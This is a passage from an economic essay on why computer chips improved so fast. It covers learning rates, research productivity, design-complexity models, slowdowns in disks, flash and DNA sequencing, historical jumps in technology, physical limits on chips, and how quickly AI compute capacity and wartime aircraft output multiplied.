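| Solar modules | 12% | 32% | 23% |
| Polypropylene | 10% | 41% | 17% |
| Phenol | 8% | 9% | 45% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 36% | 5% |

The four technologies whose costs fell fastest are also the four whose cumulative production grew fastest. Phenol had about the same learning rate as transistors, but its cumulative production took nearly eight years to double, compared with 14 months for transistors.

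Transistors got cheaper about 4.1 times as fast as solar modules. Faster growth in production accounts for a factor of 1.8, and a larger α accounts for the remaining factor of 2.2. If transistor production had grown only as fast as solar production, with α unchanged, the cost of a transistor would have halved every 2.6 years instead of every 1.4.

But rapid growth in output does not guarantee rapid progress. Cumulative production of polypropylene and wind turbines grew faster than that of solar modules, yet their costs fell more slowly. The highest learning rates in the data are also hard to believe. Milk's is 83 percent because production grew so slowly that, under Wright's law, a tiny increase in cumulative production must account for all the industry's progress. Lafond and colleagues also had to estimate how much each industry had produced before its records began, and this correction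 raises the learning rates of slow-growing products further.

Data from individual chipmakers give a better idea of what experience contributes. In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) studied quarterly shipments of seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992. Within a generation, costs fell about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, mostly because fewer chips were defective. A manufacturer might discard 90 percent of its chips early in a generation's production and less than 10 percent later. The industry had long quoted a learning rate of 28 percent, which Irwin and Klenow traced through government reports to price data in a 1976 Morgan Stanley newsletter.

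Goldberg and colleagues estimate about 22 percent for chip factories, using data from 2004 to 2019. So factories that make chips seem to learn about as fast as those that make aircraft or solar modules. (Lafond and colleagues suspect that the classic 20 percent for aircraft reflects a biased choice of examples, so the close agreement may be partly luck.)

This leaves a large part of the chip rate unexplained. With a learning rate of 20 percent, the growth in DRAM production would have cut costs by about 20 percent a year, less than half the actual 45 percent. Even that estimate is probably too high, because Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation helped significantly with the next in only two of the seven cases. A manufacturer that starts each generation with poor yields can repeat the same gains each time without improving on the last generation's yields. Raising the share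 of working chips from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of each working chip at most ninefold, whereas the cost of DRAM fell about 9 million-fold over the 37 years in Lafond and colleagues' data. Most of that decline must have come from the move to new generations, which packed more memory into each chip.

Output growth is partly a result of shrinking, because output is measured in transistors rather than chips. When a new process doubles density, a factory makes twice as many transistors from the same number of wafers. Shrinking alone would account for about 40 to 60 percent of the growth in transistor production. Treating output growth as a separate cause of falling costs would therefore count shrinking twice.

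Lower prices can also raise production, since people buy more chips when chips get cheaper. Peacetime data seldom show whether production lowers prices, because cumulative production grows so smoothly that its effects are hard to distinguish from those of time. For primary aluminium, the yearly growth rate of production had a standard deviation of 26 percentage points, while that of cumulative production had one of only 4, because a bad year barely changes the running total.

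The Second World War provided a better test, because armies ordered equipment for reasons that had little to do with its price. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) found that experience and outside technical progress both reduced the cost of military products, by roughly similar amounts. If transistors followed the same pattern, experience would account for about half of their cost decline, though the DRAM estimates suggest that its direct effect is smaller.

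Growing output also speeds up improvement indirectly, because a company that expects to sell more chips has a stronger reason to pay for research and new equipment. Factory learning rates don't measure this effect. Engine makers sell into a market that grows much more slowly, so they gain less from learning and have less reason to invest.

### Research effort

Chipmakers and their suppliers have expanded their research enormously. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat the growth rate of a technology as the product of two terms:

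growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) finds that doubling chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Since density kept doubling at roughly the same pace, research productivity must have fallen about 18-fold, or about 7 percent a year over some 43 years.

Chips were already improving at least as quickly in the early 1970s, with about one-eighteenth of the researchers, so the larger workforce cannot explain why they began improving so fast. The extra effort kept the rate from falling, and an industry with a less profitable product might have given up much earlier.

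Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity has also fallen in other fields, and the annual decline for chips does not look unusual by comparison. They estimate that research productivity fell by 6 to 10 percent a year for corn yields, depending on which research they count, and by 3 to 4 percent a year for new drugs.

Compared with corn, chips are exceptional because improving them got harder slowly relative to the gains. Chip density doubled about 21 times while the effort needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling made the next one only about 15 percent harder. Corn yields take about 35 years to double, and over that time the estimated declines in research productivity would make further progress roughly 10 to 30 times as hard. The difficulty may rise so much more with each doubling because corn, like an engine, has to produce a physical quantity from limited energy.

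All these results depend on treating every doubling as the same amount of progress. A doubling in 1971 added a few thousand transistors to a chip, and a doubling in 2014 added billions. If progress means the number of transistors added to a given area, each researcher achieved more than 100,000 times as much in 2014 as in 1971. Doublings are still the better unit for comparing chips with other industries, because transistor counts can't be compared with measures such as corn yields. But the claim that researchers have become less productive is true only when progress is measured in doublings.

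The ratio of progress to effort may also fall for reasons other than harder problems. Nintil asks whether some companies, such as Intel, got worse at research. A company's pace can differ from its industry's, as Intel's has. In 1991 Intel adopted a new process three years after the memory makers had. Flamm calculates that it caught up by 1997, by moving to a new process every two years while its competitors took three. But one company's mistakes can hardly account for an 18-fold rise in research, and the ratio also fell for corn and drugs, which suggests a more general cause.

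### How the parts depend on one another

A technology may also improve slowly because its parts depend on one another. For example, raising the steam temperature in a power plant may require stronger alloys in the boiler, the pipes and the turbine, so the improvement pays only if the changes together cost less than the fuel they save. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) presents a mathematical model of this problem.

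Their imaginary technology has n components, each with its own cost. Changing one component affects d components in total, including itself. Inventors then improve the design by trial and error:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that depend on it.
3. Draw new costs for the whole group at random.
4. Keep the changes if the group's total cost falls, and otherwise discard them.

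In the case of a single component, each attempt at improvement draws a new cost evenly from between 0 and 1. The attempt succeeds if the new cost is below the current cost c, which happens with probability c. A success halves the cost on average, so the expected fall per attempt is c × c/2, or c²/2. This makes cost roughly proportional to 1/t after t attempts. Each success brings the same proportional gain on average, but successes become rarer as the cost falls.

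When several components have to change together, success is less likely because the new costs must add up to less than the old ones. McNerney and colleagues show that, after many attempts, cost follows

cost ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

where γ measures how hard it is to find a better version of any one component. This is Wright's law with α = 1/(γd), if cumulative production is a good stand-in for the number of attempts. With γ = 1, a technology whose parts are independent (d = 1) has a learning rate of 50 percent. If each change affects three components, the learning rate falls to about 20 percent, a typical figure in factory studies.

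The total number of components does not affect the long-run rate of improvement, so a chip with billions of transistors could improve quickly if engineers can change one part without redesigning many others.

Real designs have some components with many connections and others with few. McNerney and colleagues find that the component that is hardest to improve eventually determines the pace of the whole technology. A component can improve when inventors pick it or when they pick another component that affects it, so its pace depends on the easiest of these routes. The design complexity is the value of d for the easiest route to improving the hardest component. If one component is much harder to improve than the rest, it eventually dominates the total cost, and progress comes in rare, large jumps. Progress is steadier when several components are equally hard to improve.

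Memory may be such a bottleneck in AI chips. It has improved more slowly than processing speed and makes up a growing share of component costs. The model would predict that growing share, but a memory shortage or larger amounts of memory per chip could also cause it.

The model fits several facts, but McNerney and colleagues did not test its main prediction. They proposed testing it by counting the dependencies in real designs, using the charts engineers draw to track them, and comparing the counts with historical learning rates. However, γ is hard to measure separately, so a technology that improves slowly might have either a design with many dependencies or components that are individually hard to improve. The count also depends on how finely engineers divide the design, since an "electrical system" can be one component or hundreds.

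The model's picture of invention is also too simple for chips. Engineers do not choose changes at random, and they can alter the network of dependencies, which the model holds fixed. A new manufacturing process requires many technologies to advance together, and the industry's roadmap dealt with those dependencies by planning the changes jointly. Shrinking the transistors then made all of them cheaper at once, whereas in the model inventors improve one small group of components at a time.

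The model can also match the chip record only if attempts increased very rapidly. Research effort grew about 7 percent a year, while the cost of a transistor fell 50 percent a year. If attempts had grown only as fast as research effort, α would have to be about 7, but it cannot exceed 1 when γ = 1. Either each researcher came to try far more ideas, perhaps with the help of faster computers, or most of the progress came from something outside the model, most obviously shrinking transistors. Design structure therefore seems to explain the rapid improvement of chips less well than the slow improvement of power plants.

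### Which causes do other fast technologies share?

Hard disks have the most in common with chips. They store bits as magnetic patterns on a surface, and although the physics is different, halving the length and width of each pattern quadruples the number that fit in the same area, as it does with transistors. The total storage produced also grew about as fast as the number of transistors produced.

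Other fast-improving technologies also handle information, but they don't shrink it in quite the same way as chips. An optical fibre can carry more signals without getting bigger, because light pulses take up hardly any room and engineers can send many colours at once. DNA sequencing machines read huge numbers of fragments side by side on a small surface. Neither technology has to move a fixed mass or deliver a fixed amount of energy to its user. The study of learning rates omits sequencing because no production data exist for it, so the study cannot show how much growing use contributed to sequencing's improvement.

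The fall in laser diode prices depended more on growing output. Their learning rate was only 17 percent, below that of solar modules, but their cumulative production more than doubled each year. A technology can therefore become cheaper very quickly with an ordinary learning rate, as long as its market keeps multiplying. Solar modules and batteries have also become cheaper this way, but more slowly.

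Shrinking transistors is the source of chip improvement that has weakened most clearly. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle of new manufacturing processes to 2014. He expects computing costs to fall much more slowly than in the past and software to become the main source of progress. AI chips have kept improving at their earlier pace, helped considerably by Tensor Cores and lower-precision number formats, but designers cannot repeat those gains with every new process, as they did for decades by shrinking transistors.

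Chips can keep improving at the same pace only if research effort keeps growing. If the past trend continues, the industry would need about twice as many researchers every ten years, unless AI does more of the work.

Growing output is the cause least likely to weaken soon, because sales of AI computing power are still rising rapidly. More than half of that growth, in log terms, comes from higher spending rather than better chips. If spending stopped growing, manufacturers would gain experience more slowly and have less reason to pay for the next improvement.

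## How long do fast rates of improvement last?

Improvement has already slowed in hard disks, the technology most like chips. The price of a gigabyte halved about every year around 2000, but only about every five years after 2010. Flash memory and DNA sequencing slowed in a similar way. All three kept improving, and even at their slower rates they outpaced the typical technology, whose costs take ten years to halve.

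### Fast trends that slowed

Byrne (2015), in *Prices for Data Storage Equipment and the State of IT Innovation*, compares disk prices with density, the number of bits that fit on a square inch of disk. Density doubled every year from 1996 to 2003, grew 30 percent a year until 2010 and then only 10 percent a year. The decline in price per gigabyte also slowed, from 51 percent a year in the first period to 34 percent in the second and 13 percent from 2010 to 2014, so the time prices took to halve rose from one year to 1.7 years and then to five.

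Growth in disk density had begun to slow before floods damaged many disk factories in Thailand in 2011, and it stayed slow long afterward. Prices rose 63 percent the year after the floods. *Data Storage Trends* (Lauhoff and Shahidi, 2026) finds that the cost of disk storage fell 13 percent a year from 2012 to 2025. Because the floods had inflated the 2012 price, the underlying decline was probably even slower.

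The lasting cause was technical. A disk stores each bit in a patch of magnetic grains, and if the grains get too small, ordinary heat can flip them. A more stable material prevents this, but the drive must then heat each spot to write on it. *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (2026) reports that Seagate, a disk maker, worked on heat-assisted recording for more than 25 years. Seagate began shipping the drives in quantity in early 2025, 14 years after a laboratory demonstration. The old technique had little room left to improve about 15 years before its replacement was ready.

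The decline in prices slowed less for complete storage systems. Byrne's index for large systems, which also contain controllers and sometimes flash memory, fell 30 percent a year from 2004 to 2009 and 22 percent a year from 2009 to 2014. Its halving time rose from 1.9 years to 2.8.

Shanklin (2026), in *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI*, reports that disk prices had doubled by September 2026 because AI datacenters need so much storage. Loynds (2026), in *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled*, adds that disrupted helium supplies could make the shortage worse. When costs fall 13 percent a year, a doubling in price reverses five years of declines.

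Progress in flash memory slowed less. Its density nearly doubled each year from 2000 to 2010, according to Byrne. Lauhoff and Shahidi put its growth since 2012 at 31 percent a year, a doubling time of 2.6 years. Manufacturers kept up that pace by stacking cells vertically and storing several bits in each one. The cost of flash storage fell more slowly than density rose, by 17 percent a year, halving every 3.7 years.

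The decline in DNA sequencing costs sped up, then slowed. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funds, and *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, gives the full record. Sequencing a human-sized genome cost $95 million in September 2001 and $7.1 million in October 2007, a halving time of 1.6 years. By October 2011 it cost $7,743, having halved about every five months. By May 2022 it cost $562, having halved every 2.8 years.

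NHGRI dates the sudden fall to January 2008, when the centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments at once. The new machines read shorter fragments, so NHGRI assumes they must cover each part of a genome 30 times instead of six. The cost of a genome therefore fell less than the cost of raw sequence, about 920-fold in the four years from October 2007 compared with more than 4,000-fold.

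The later slowdown may have happened because the centres could make the switch only once and most gains after that came from refining the same method. Wetterstrand and LoTempio attribute a drop in cost in 2015, from about $4,000 to $1,400 in six months, to running many machines in parallel with largely unchanged chemistry.

The other possible cause is weak competition. *Séquençage de l'ADN* (2025) describes a decade in which Illumina dominated the market with very few rivals. New competitors have since appeared. The Sanger Institute's *Genomics gets faster, cheaper, and more accurate* (2024) gives the institute's cost as about $500 per genome and says that a machine from one of Illumina's rivals might cut it to $100. Illumina (2025) puts the price at around $200, down from $1,000 in 2015, which is a halving time of 4.3 years. Company prices often leave out labour and equipment that NHGRI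 counts, so they cannot extend its series. If competition now makes prices fall quickly, weak competition probably explains part of the slowdown. NVIDIA's large margins raise the same possibility for AI chips.

| Technology and measure | Fast period | Years to double or halve | Later period | Years to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks, price per gigabyte | 1996–2003 | 1.0 | 2010–2014 | 5.0 |
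| Flash memory, density | 2000–2010 | about 1 | 2012–2025 | 2.6 |
| DNA sequencing, cost per genome | 2007–2011 | 0.4 | 2011–2022 | 2.8 |
| Desktop processors, speed on whole-number programs | 1995–2000 | 1.5 | 2005–2012 | 4.4 |

In these four cases, the doubling or halving time became about three to seven times as long. The length of the fast periods varied more. Sequencing costs halved every five months for only four years, while the halving time for disk prices stayed under two years from 1988 to 2010. This section includes these technologies because they slowed, so they can illustrate slowdowns but can't be used to estimate how often slowdowns happen.

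### Sudden jumps

Progress can also jump suddenly above its past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) searched the history of technology for such jumps. The researchers collected candidates from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. They then looked for measures with historical data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

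They measured each jump by how many years early it arrived:

jump = (new value − last value) / past yearly progress − years elapsed

Suppose a measure was at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it is now at 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a jump of 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer jump large. It calls a jump robust if its researchers judge that the new value is clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

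Ten events produced large, robust jumps:

| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
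| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| Superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

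Several of these jumps were less useful than they look. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that the first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but never filled its holds and ran at a loss. The size of its jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. Royal Navy ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that trend.

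Other jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aircraft got faster year by year, but none of that progress counted toward the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aircraft were about four times as fast as the best liners. A forecaster who had tracked the range of aircraft as well as the speed of ships could have predicted the jump.

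The study does not show how often trends jump, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They found a large, robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, and treat this as a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even this bound is uncertain, because they examined some trends for only short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. Large, robust jumps occurred on average about once per thousand years of a trend.

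The method also makes jumps much harder to find in fast trends. The mileage of American vehicles doubles in 47 years, so a model only 16 percent above the trend would be ten years early. For a measure that doubles every two years, a ten-year jump requires a 32-fold gain over the trend, and a 100-year jump requires a gain of about a million billion times. NVIDIA's 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores together brought a roughly tenfold gain, worth about six years of progress at the underlying rate, which is too little to count as a moderate jump. This may partly explain why AI Impacts found smooth progress in particle accelerators and telecommunications, two other fast fields.

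A change in the rate of improvement matters more to a ten-year forecast than a single jump does. Grace counts sharp changes in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 kelvins a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 afterwards. The total number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years until shortly after the invention of printing, then every 43 years. The record speed of aircraft rose by 16 miles per hour each year before 1956 and by 129 afterwards, although airliners soon stopped getting faster.

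Grace calls this link between jumps and new rates a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old pace. DNA sequencing fits this, since its jump in 2008 began four years of much faster progress. But a search for upward jumps mostly finds accelerations, so the study provides little evidence about how often fast trends slow down, as disks did.

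### S-curves or steady gains?

Forecasters disagree about whether such slowdowns are normal. Some expect a technology to follow an S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as it nears a limit. Others point to industries that have improved steadily for decades and argue that a new technique usually takes over when an old one stops improving.

The simplest S-curve is the logistic curve. If y is performance, K is the ceiling and r is the early log rate, then at any moment

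log rate = r · (1 − y/K)

On an S-curve, performance at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90 percent of its original rate, a slowdown that noisy data could easily hide. When the rate has fallen by half, performance is at half its ceiling and has only one doubling left. A technology with an early doubling time of two years would go from a tenth of its ceiling to half in a little over six years. Because an S-curve looks almost exponential until performance nears the ceiling, a long exponential record is weak evidence against one.

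Computing is the best-known evidence that fast improvement can outlast any single technology. Early machines used relays, which are switches with moving metal contacts. Valves replaced them in the 1940s and switched far faster because only electrons had to move. Transistors then did the same job in less space, with less power and fewer failures, and manufacturers later put many of them on one chip. The futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted the computing power a dollar buys across all these technologies and found that it kept growing at an increasing rate.

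*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* extends Kurzweil's chart to 2023 by adding one new GPU. It argues that doubling times of two or three years describe only the current technique, GPUs, and so leave out the gain from whatever comes next. On its curve, the doubling time was 0.93 years in 2023 and getting shorter. If that curve held, computing would become about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times on an ordinary exponential trend.

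Later data do not support that forecast. At a constant doubling time of 0.93 years, performance per dollar would have risen about ninefold in three years, but at Epoch AI's rate of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025, it would have risen 3.3-fold. The essay's curve was also fitted by eye, and readers objected that it had no theory behind it. One of them, a former chip designer, pointed out that successive 100-fold gains in performance per dollar had taken six, nine and eleven years, with the last ending in 2023. Those figures imply doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years, so progress was slowing rather than speeding up.

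Both views can be right, because a single technique may level off while the function it serves keeps improving, as computing did when valves replaced relays. But the next technique may arrive late or never. Disk makers waited about 15 years for heat-assisted recording, and the subsonic jet airliner has had no lasting successor. The change in the growth rate of disk density is also evidence against Lienhard's claim that a technology improves at one rate throughout its life.

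To tell the two views apart, researchers would need to plot each technique separately, as well as the best technique available at each date. If the steady view is right, new techniques should usually overtake old ones before the old ones slow much, and gaps like the one in disks should be rare. The sample would have to include functions for which no new technique appeared. Researchers could also fit both curves to data up to a past date and see which better predicts the following years. They should take the S-curve's ceiling from physics where possible, because early data can fit a wide range of ceilings. They should also hold input prices constant, since cheaper materials can make a product cheaper without any change in technique.

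For chips, the test would be whether a replacement for the silicon transistor is already improving quickly and approaching it in cost. Readers of the essay suggest optical computing and spintronics, which stores information in the spin of electrons. Customers cannot yet buy either in place of silicon chips, the way they could once buy transistors in place of valves.

### How close are chips to their limits?

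The most distant limit is Landauer's bound. NVIDIA's B200 is 27 doublings of efficiency away from it, or 17, the figure given earlier, if each operation erases a thousand bits.

Real circuits also need a margin against thermal noise, the random motion that can flip a bit. One reader of the essay on super-exponential growth puts a realistic minimum at more than 100kT per erased bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is about 144 times Landauer's bound, so it removes another seven doublings and leaves ten. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle allow more doublings, but it needs more operations and more space.

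*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that chips made with the present kind of transistor can perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. This central estimate is based on the total energy that a chip uses to switch transistors and charge the wires between them, plus the energy it loses to leakage. NVIDIA's B200 and B300, the generation that most buyers had moved to by the start of 2026, perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, so roughly nine doublings remain. Energy per operation has halved every 2.6 years since 2020. At that pace, nine doublings would take about 23 years.

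A limit on speed may be closer. In 2022 an Epoch AI model of transistor size and core counts predicted that GPUs would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ 32-bit operations per second. The B200 already performs about 0.8 × 10¹⁴ with its ordinary cores, which leaves between a third of a doubling and nearly four doublings before the predicted ceiling. The former chip designer doubts that silicon will level off in the 2030s, partly because AI will help to design chips, but expects slower progress. The model's ceiling excludes gains from Tensor Cores and lower precision, which have provided much of the recent progress in AI chips.

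The density of on-chip memory is already improving much more slowly than it used to. Processors keep the data they need soonest in static memory, or SRAM. At TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, the smallest SRAM cell, which stores one bit, shrank from 0.127 square micrometres in 2011 to 0.027 in 2018, so density doubled about every three years. The cell measured 0.021 in 2020, was no smaller in the main version of the next process, and reached about 0.0175 with the process that entered production in late 2025. At the rate since 2020, doubling SRAM density would take about 20 years. Designers can give memory more area instead, but that leaves less room for arithmetic or makes the chip more expensive.

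Industry roadmaps forecast further gains in density, mostly from stacking transistors in layers. The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, which the engineering society IEEE sponsors, projects that the spacing of transistor gates will fall from 45 nanometres in 2025 to 38 in 2034, and that of the finest wires from 20 to 16. These spacings largely determine how much area a transistor needs, so the reductions would raise density by about half, or 0.6 doublings. The roadmap also projects two layers of transistors by 2031 and four by 2034, which would add two doublings. If all of this happens on time, density will double about every three and a half years between 2025 and 2034.

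Stacking doesn't bring all the benefits of shrinking. Each layer needs processing, so the cost of a transistor may fall much less than density rises, as seems to have happened with flash memory. Adding layers also doesn't make the transistors more efficient, and heat may force designers to leave many of them off at any moment.

TSMC's nearer-term plans show that new processes now improve efficiency only slowly. The company says the process it plans for 2028 will use up to 30 percent less power than its 2025 process at the same speed. At that rate, energy use would halve in about six years. To keep halving it every 2.6 years, chip designers would have to get more than half of the improvement from sources other than the process.

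| Limit or target | Distance from Blackwell chips, in doublings |
|---|---|
| Landauer's bound, one bit erased per 16-bit operation | 27 |
| Landauer's bound, a thousand bits erased | 17 |
| The same, with a margin for thermal noise | 10 |
| Energy efficiency of present transistor technology | 9 |
| 32-bit speed in Epoch AI's 2022 model | 0.3 to 3.6 |
| Transistor density by 2034, from shrinking alone | 0.6 |
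| Transistor density by 2034, with four layers | 2.6 |

Ten years at the long-run rate would bring five doublings of performance per dollar. The energy limits allow that many, but the density roadmap provides only about half of them, even with four layers. The rest would have to come from better designs, cheaper manufacturing or lower margins.

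## How fast can an industry multiply its output?

Computing capacity can keep growing even if chips stop improving, because manufacturers can make more of them. The capacity sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, when buyers rushed to get NVIDIA's H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of this, but it is not statistically significant, and buyers may have been between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of its newest chips, Rubin, by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026. A new chip generation can change the figures a lot. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the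 newer chips were faster.

### Capacity sold, capacity in use and the largest site

The world's total capacity is the sum of each quarter's sales minus the chips that owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that all the AI chips sold by about the start of 2026 were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The sales figures are estimates, and most of their 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two.

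When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest 12 months provide 60 percent of the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5), and those sold in the latest two years provide 84 percent. Retiring older chips therefore hardly affects the total. Installation delays matter more, because if every chip took six months to come online, about 63 percent of the capacity sold would be in use.

If yearly sales stayed at their latest level, the total would still rise by 60 percent in the next year and by a little under 40 percent the year after. Sales have not levelled off so far, and Li's figure of 2.6-fold growth in the total over one year is close to the growth in sales.

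The largest single datacenter has grown faster than either. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, rising from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to about 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. But the record holder at the end of 2025 had only about 3 percent of the world's capacity, so the record can keep rising quickly just because companies put more of their chips in one place. Under known plans, the record would double more slowly, every ten months, from 1.1 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 in mid-2026 to 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in January 2028, although companies may still announce larger projects.

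### How much of the growth is spending?

If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, spending must be growing about 1.7-fold. This estimate is rough because the two trends overlap for only two years and use different measures of chip performance. The capacity figures use 8-bit speed, while the price-performance figures count the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures allow a more direct check. In 2025 dollars, buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023, $22 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. From the start of 2024 to the end of 2025, spending grew about 1.75-fold a year. If we rate the GB300 by its 8-bit speed, the capacity this money bought grew about 2.6-fold a year, and performance per dollar grew about 1.5-fold. These rates agree well with the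 rough split, though both calculations rely on the same sales estimates.

The sixfold surge of 2023 came almost entirely from spending, which also rose about sixfold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. Performance per dollar hardly changed. Spending growth has since slowed. In the last quarter of 2025, buyers spent 56 percent more than a year earlier. NVIDIA's datacenter revenue growth has slowed too. According to figures Epoch AI compiled from the company's accounts, that revenue rose 3.2-fold in fiscal 2024 and 2.4-fold in fiscal 2025, to $115 billion.

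Performance growth in individual supercomputers relied even more on spending. According to an Epoch AI newsletter, the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months up to 2025, and their cost doubled every 13 months. In log terms, about 70 percent of the growth in performance came from higher spending.

### American aircraft in the Second World War

The United States multiplied its output of military aircraft about as fast between 1940 and 1944. *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of wartime statistics from the Army Air Forces, records that the armed forces accepted 6,028 aircraft in 1940 and 95,272 in 1944, an average doubling time of 12 months. Growth was faster at first, with monthly output rising from 255 aircraft in January 1940 to 1,013 a year later, a doubling every six months. Monthly output peaked at 9,086 in March 1944, about five doublings above the January 1940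 level.

Counting aircraft understates the expansion, because the factories moved from small trainers to heavy bombers. Between 1943 and 1944, production of trainers fell by more than 60 percent, while production of heavy bombers rose by almost 60 percent. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, reports that the total weight of airframes rose 45-fold from 1940 to 1944. That is a doubling time of about nine months, the same as for AI computing capacity now. The value of the aircraft rose thirtyfold, from $552 million to $16.7 billion, so spending grew considerably faster than spending on AI chips has since 2024.

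The official history credits new production techniques above all. Before the war, an order for 50 aircraft counted as large, and skilled mechanics assembled each one from the floor up. By 1944 the factories had moving assembly lines and many more precision tools, which let unskilled workers do much of the work. Boeing's Seattle plant needed 35,400 hours of labour to build a B-17 bomber in January 1943 and 18,600 a year later.

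By the history's own figures, however, the main cause seems to have been a larger workforce. It grew perhaps sixteenfold, which in log terms accounts for nearly three-quarters of the growth in airframe weight produced. Output per worker rose less than threefold. The industry could find so many workers and suppliers because the government sharply cut civilian production, which left smaller manufacturers little choice but to take military work. Car companies also moved into aircraft production, and subcontractors made about 30 percent of the total airframe weight.

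Managers were harder to find than workers or factories. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 at the end of 1943. The official history quotes a study that named the time needed to build up management as one of the main limits on how fast the industry could expand.

The expansion ended because the armed forces had enough aircraft on the way. According to the official history, production was high enough by the summer of 1944 to give assurance of meeting the military's requirements. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944) reports that employment in airframe plants peaked at 936,000 in November 1943 and had fallen 18 percent by August 1944. Monthly output fell 28 percent between March and December 1944, and by August 1945 it was less than a third of its peak.

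### Expansions in peacetime

Industries that sell to ordinary buyers have usually taken longer to double their output. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, puts the doubling time at about two years for solar panels, smartphones and electric cars. Early American car manufacturers grew at a similar pace, doubling sales every 1.9 years from about 4,000 cars in 1900 to 1.5 million in 1916.

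Industrial robots have multiplied much more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar report that the number in use worldwide most recently took six years to double. That number usually grows more steadily than yearly sales.

The next table uses rounded sales figures. Its last column gives each industry's sales in the first year as a share of US output for aircraft and American cars, and of world output for the others.

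| Expansion | Fastest doubling | Doublings over the period | Starting share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, 1940–1944 | 6 months | 5 | 0.5% |
| American cars, 1900–1929 | about 1 year | 10 | 0.02% |
| Smartphones, 2007–2016 | just over 1 year | 3 to 4 | under 0.1% |
| Solar power installed each year, 2010–2024 | just over 1 year | 5 | 0.1% |
| Electric cars, 2012–2024 | about 1 year | 7 | under 0.01% |
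| AI computing capacity sold, 2023–2025 | 5 months | 5 | 0.01% |

AI chips have had the fastest single doubling and have already matched the aircraft industry's five doublings. They also started from a far smaller base, which is easier to multiply. At the start of 2023, buyers were spending about $15 billion a year on AI chips, a tiny amount relative to the world economy.

An industry's size affects how fast it can multiply its output because it has to build new factories and machines or take them from the rest of the economy. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that American manufacturers own physical capital worth about twice the value they add in a year. If they put all of that added value into new factories and equipment, they would need about two years to double their capital. A single industry can grow faster by taking machines, materials and workers from other industries, as aircraft makers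 did, but as its share of the economy grows, there is less left to take. By 1944 military aircraft accounted for more than 7 percent of US output.

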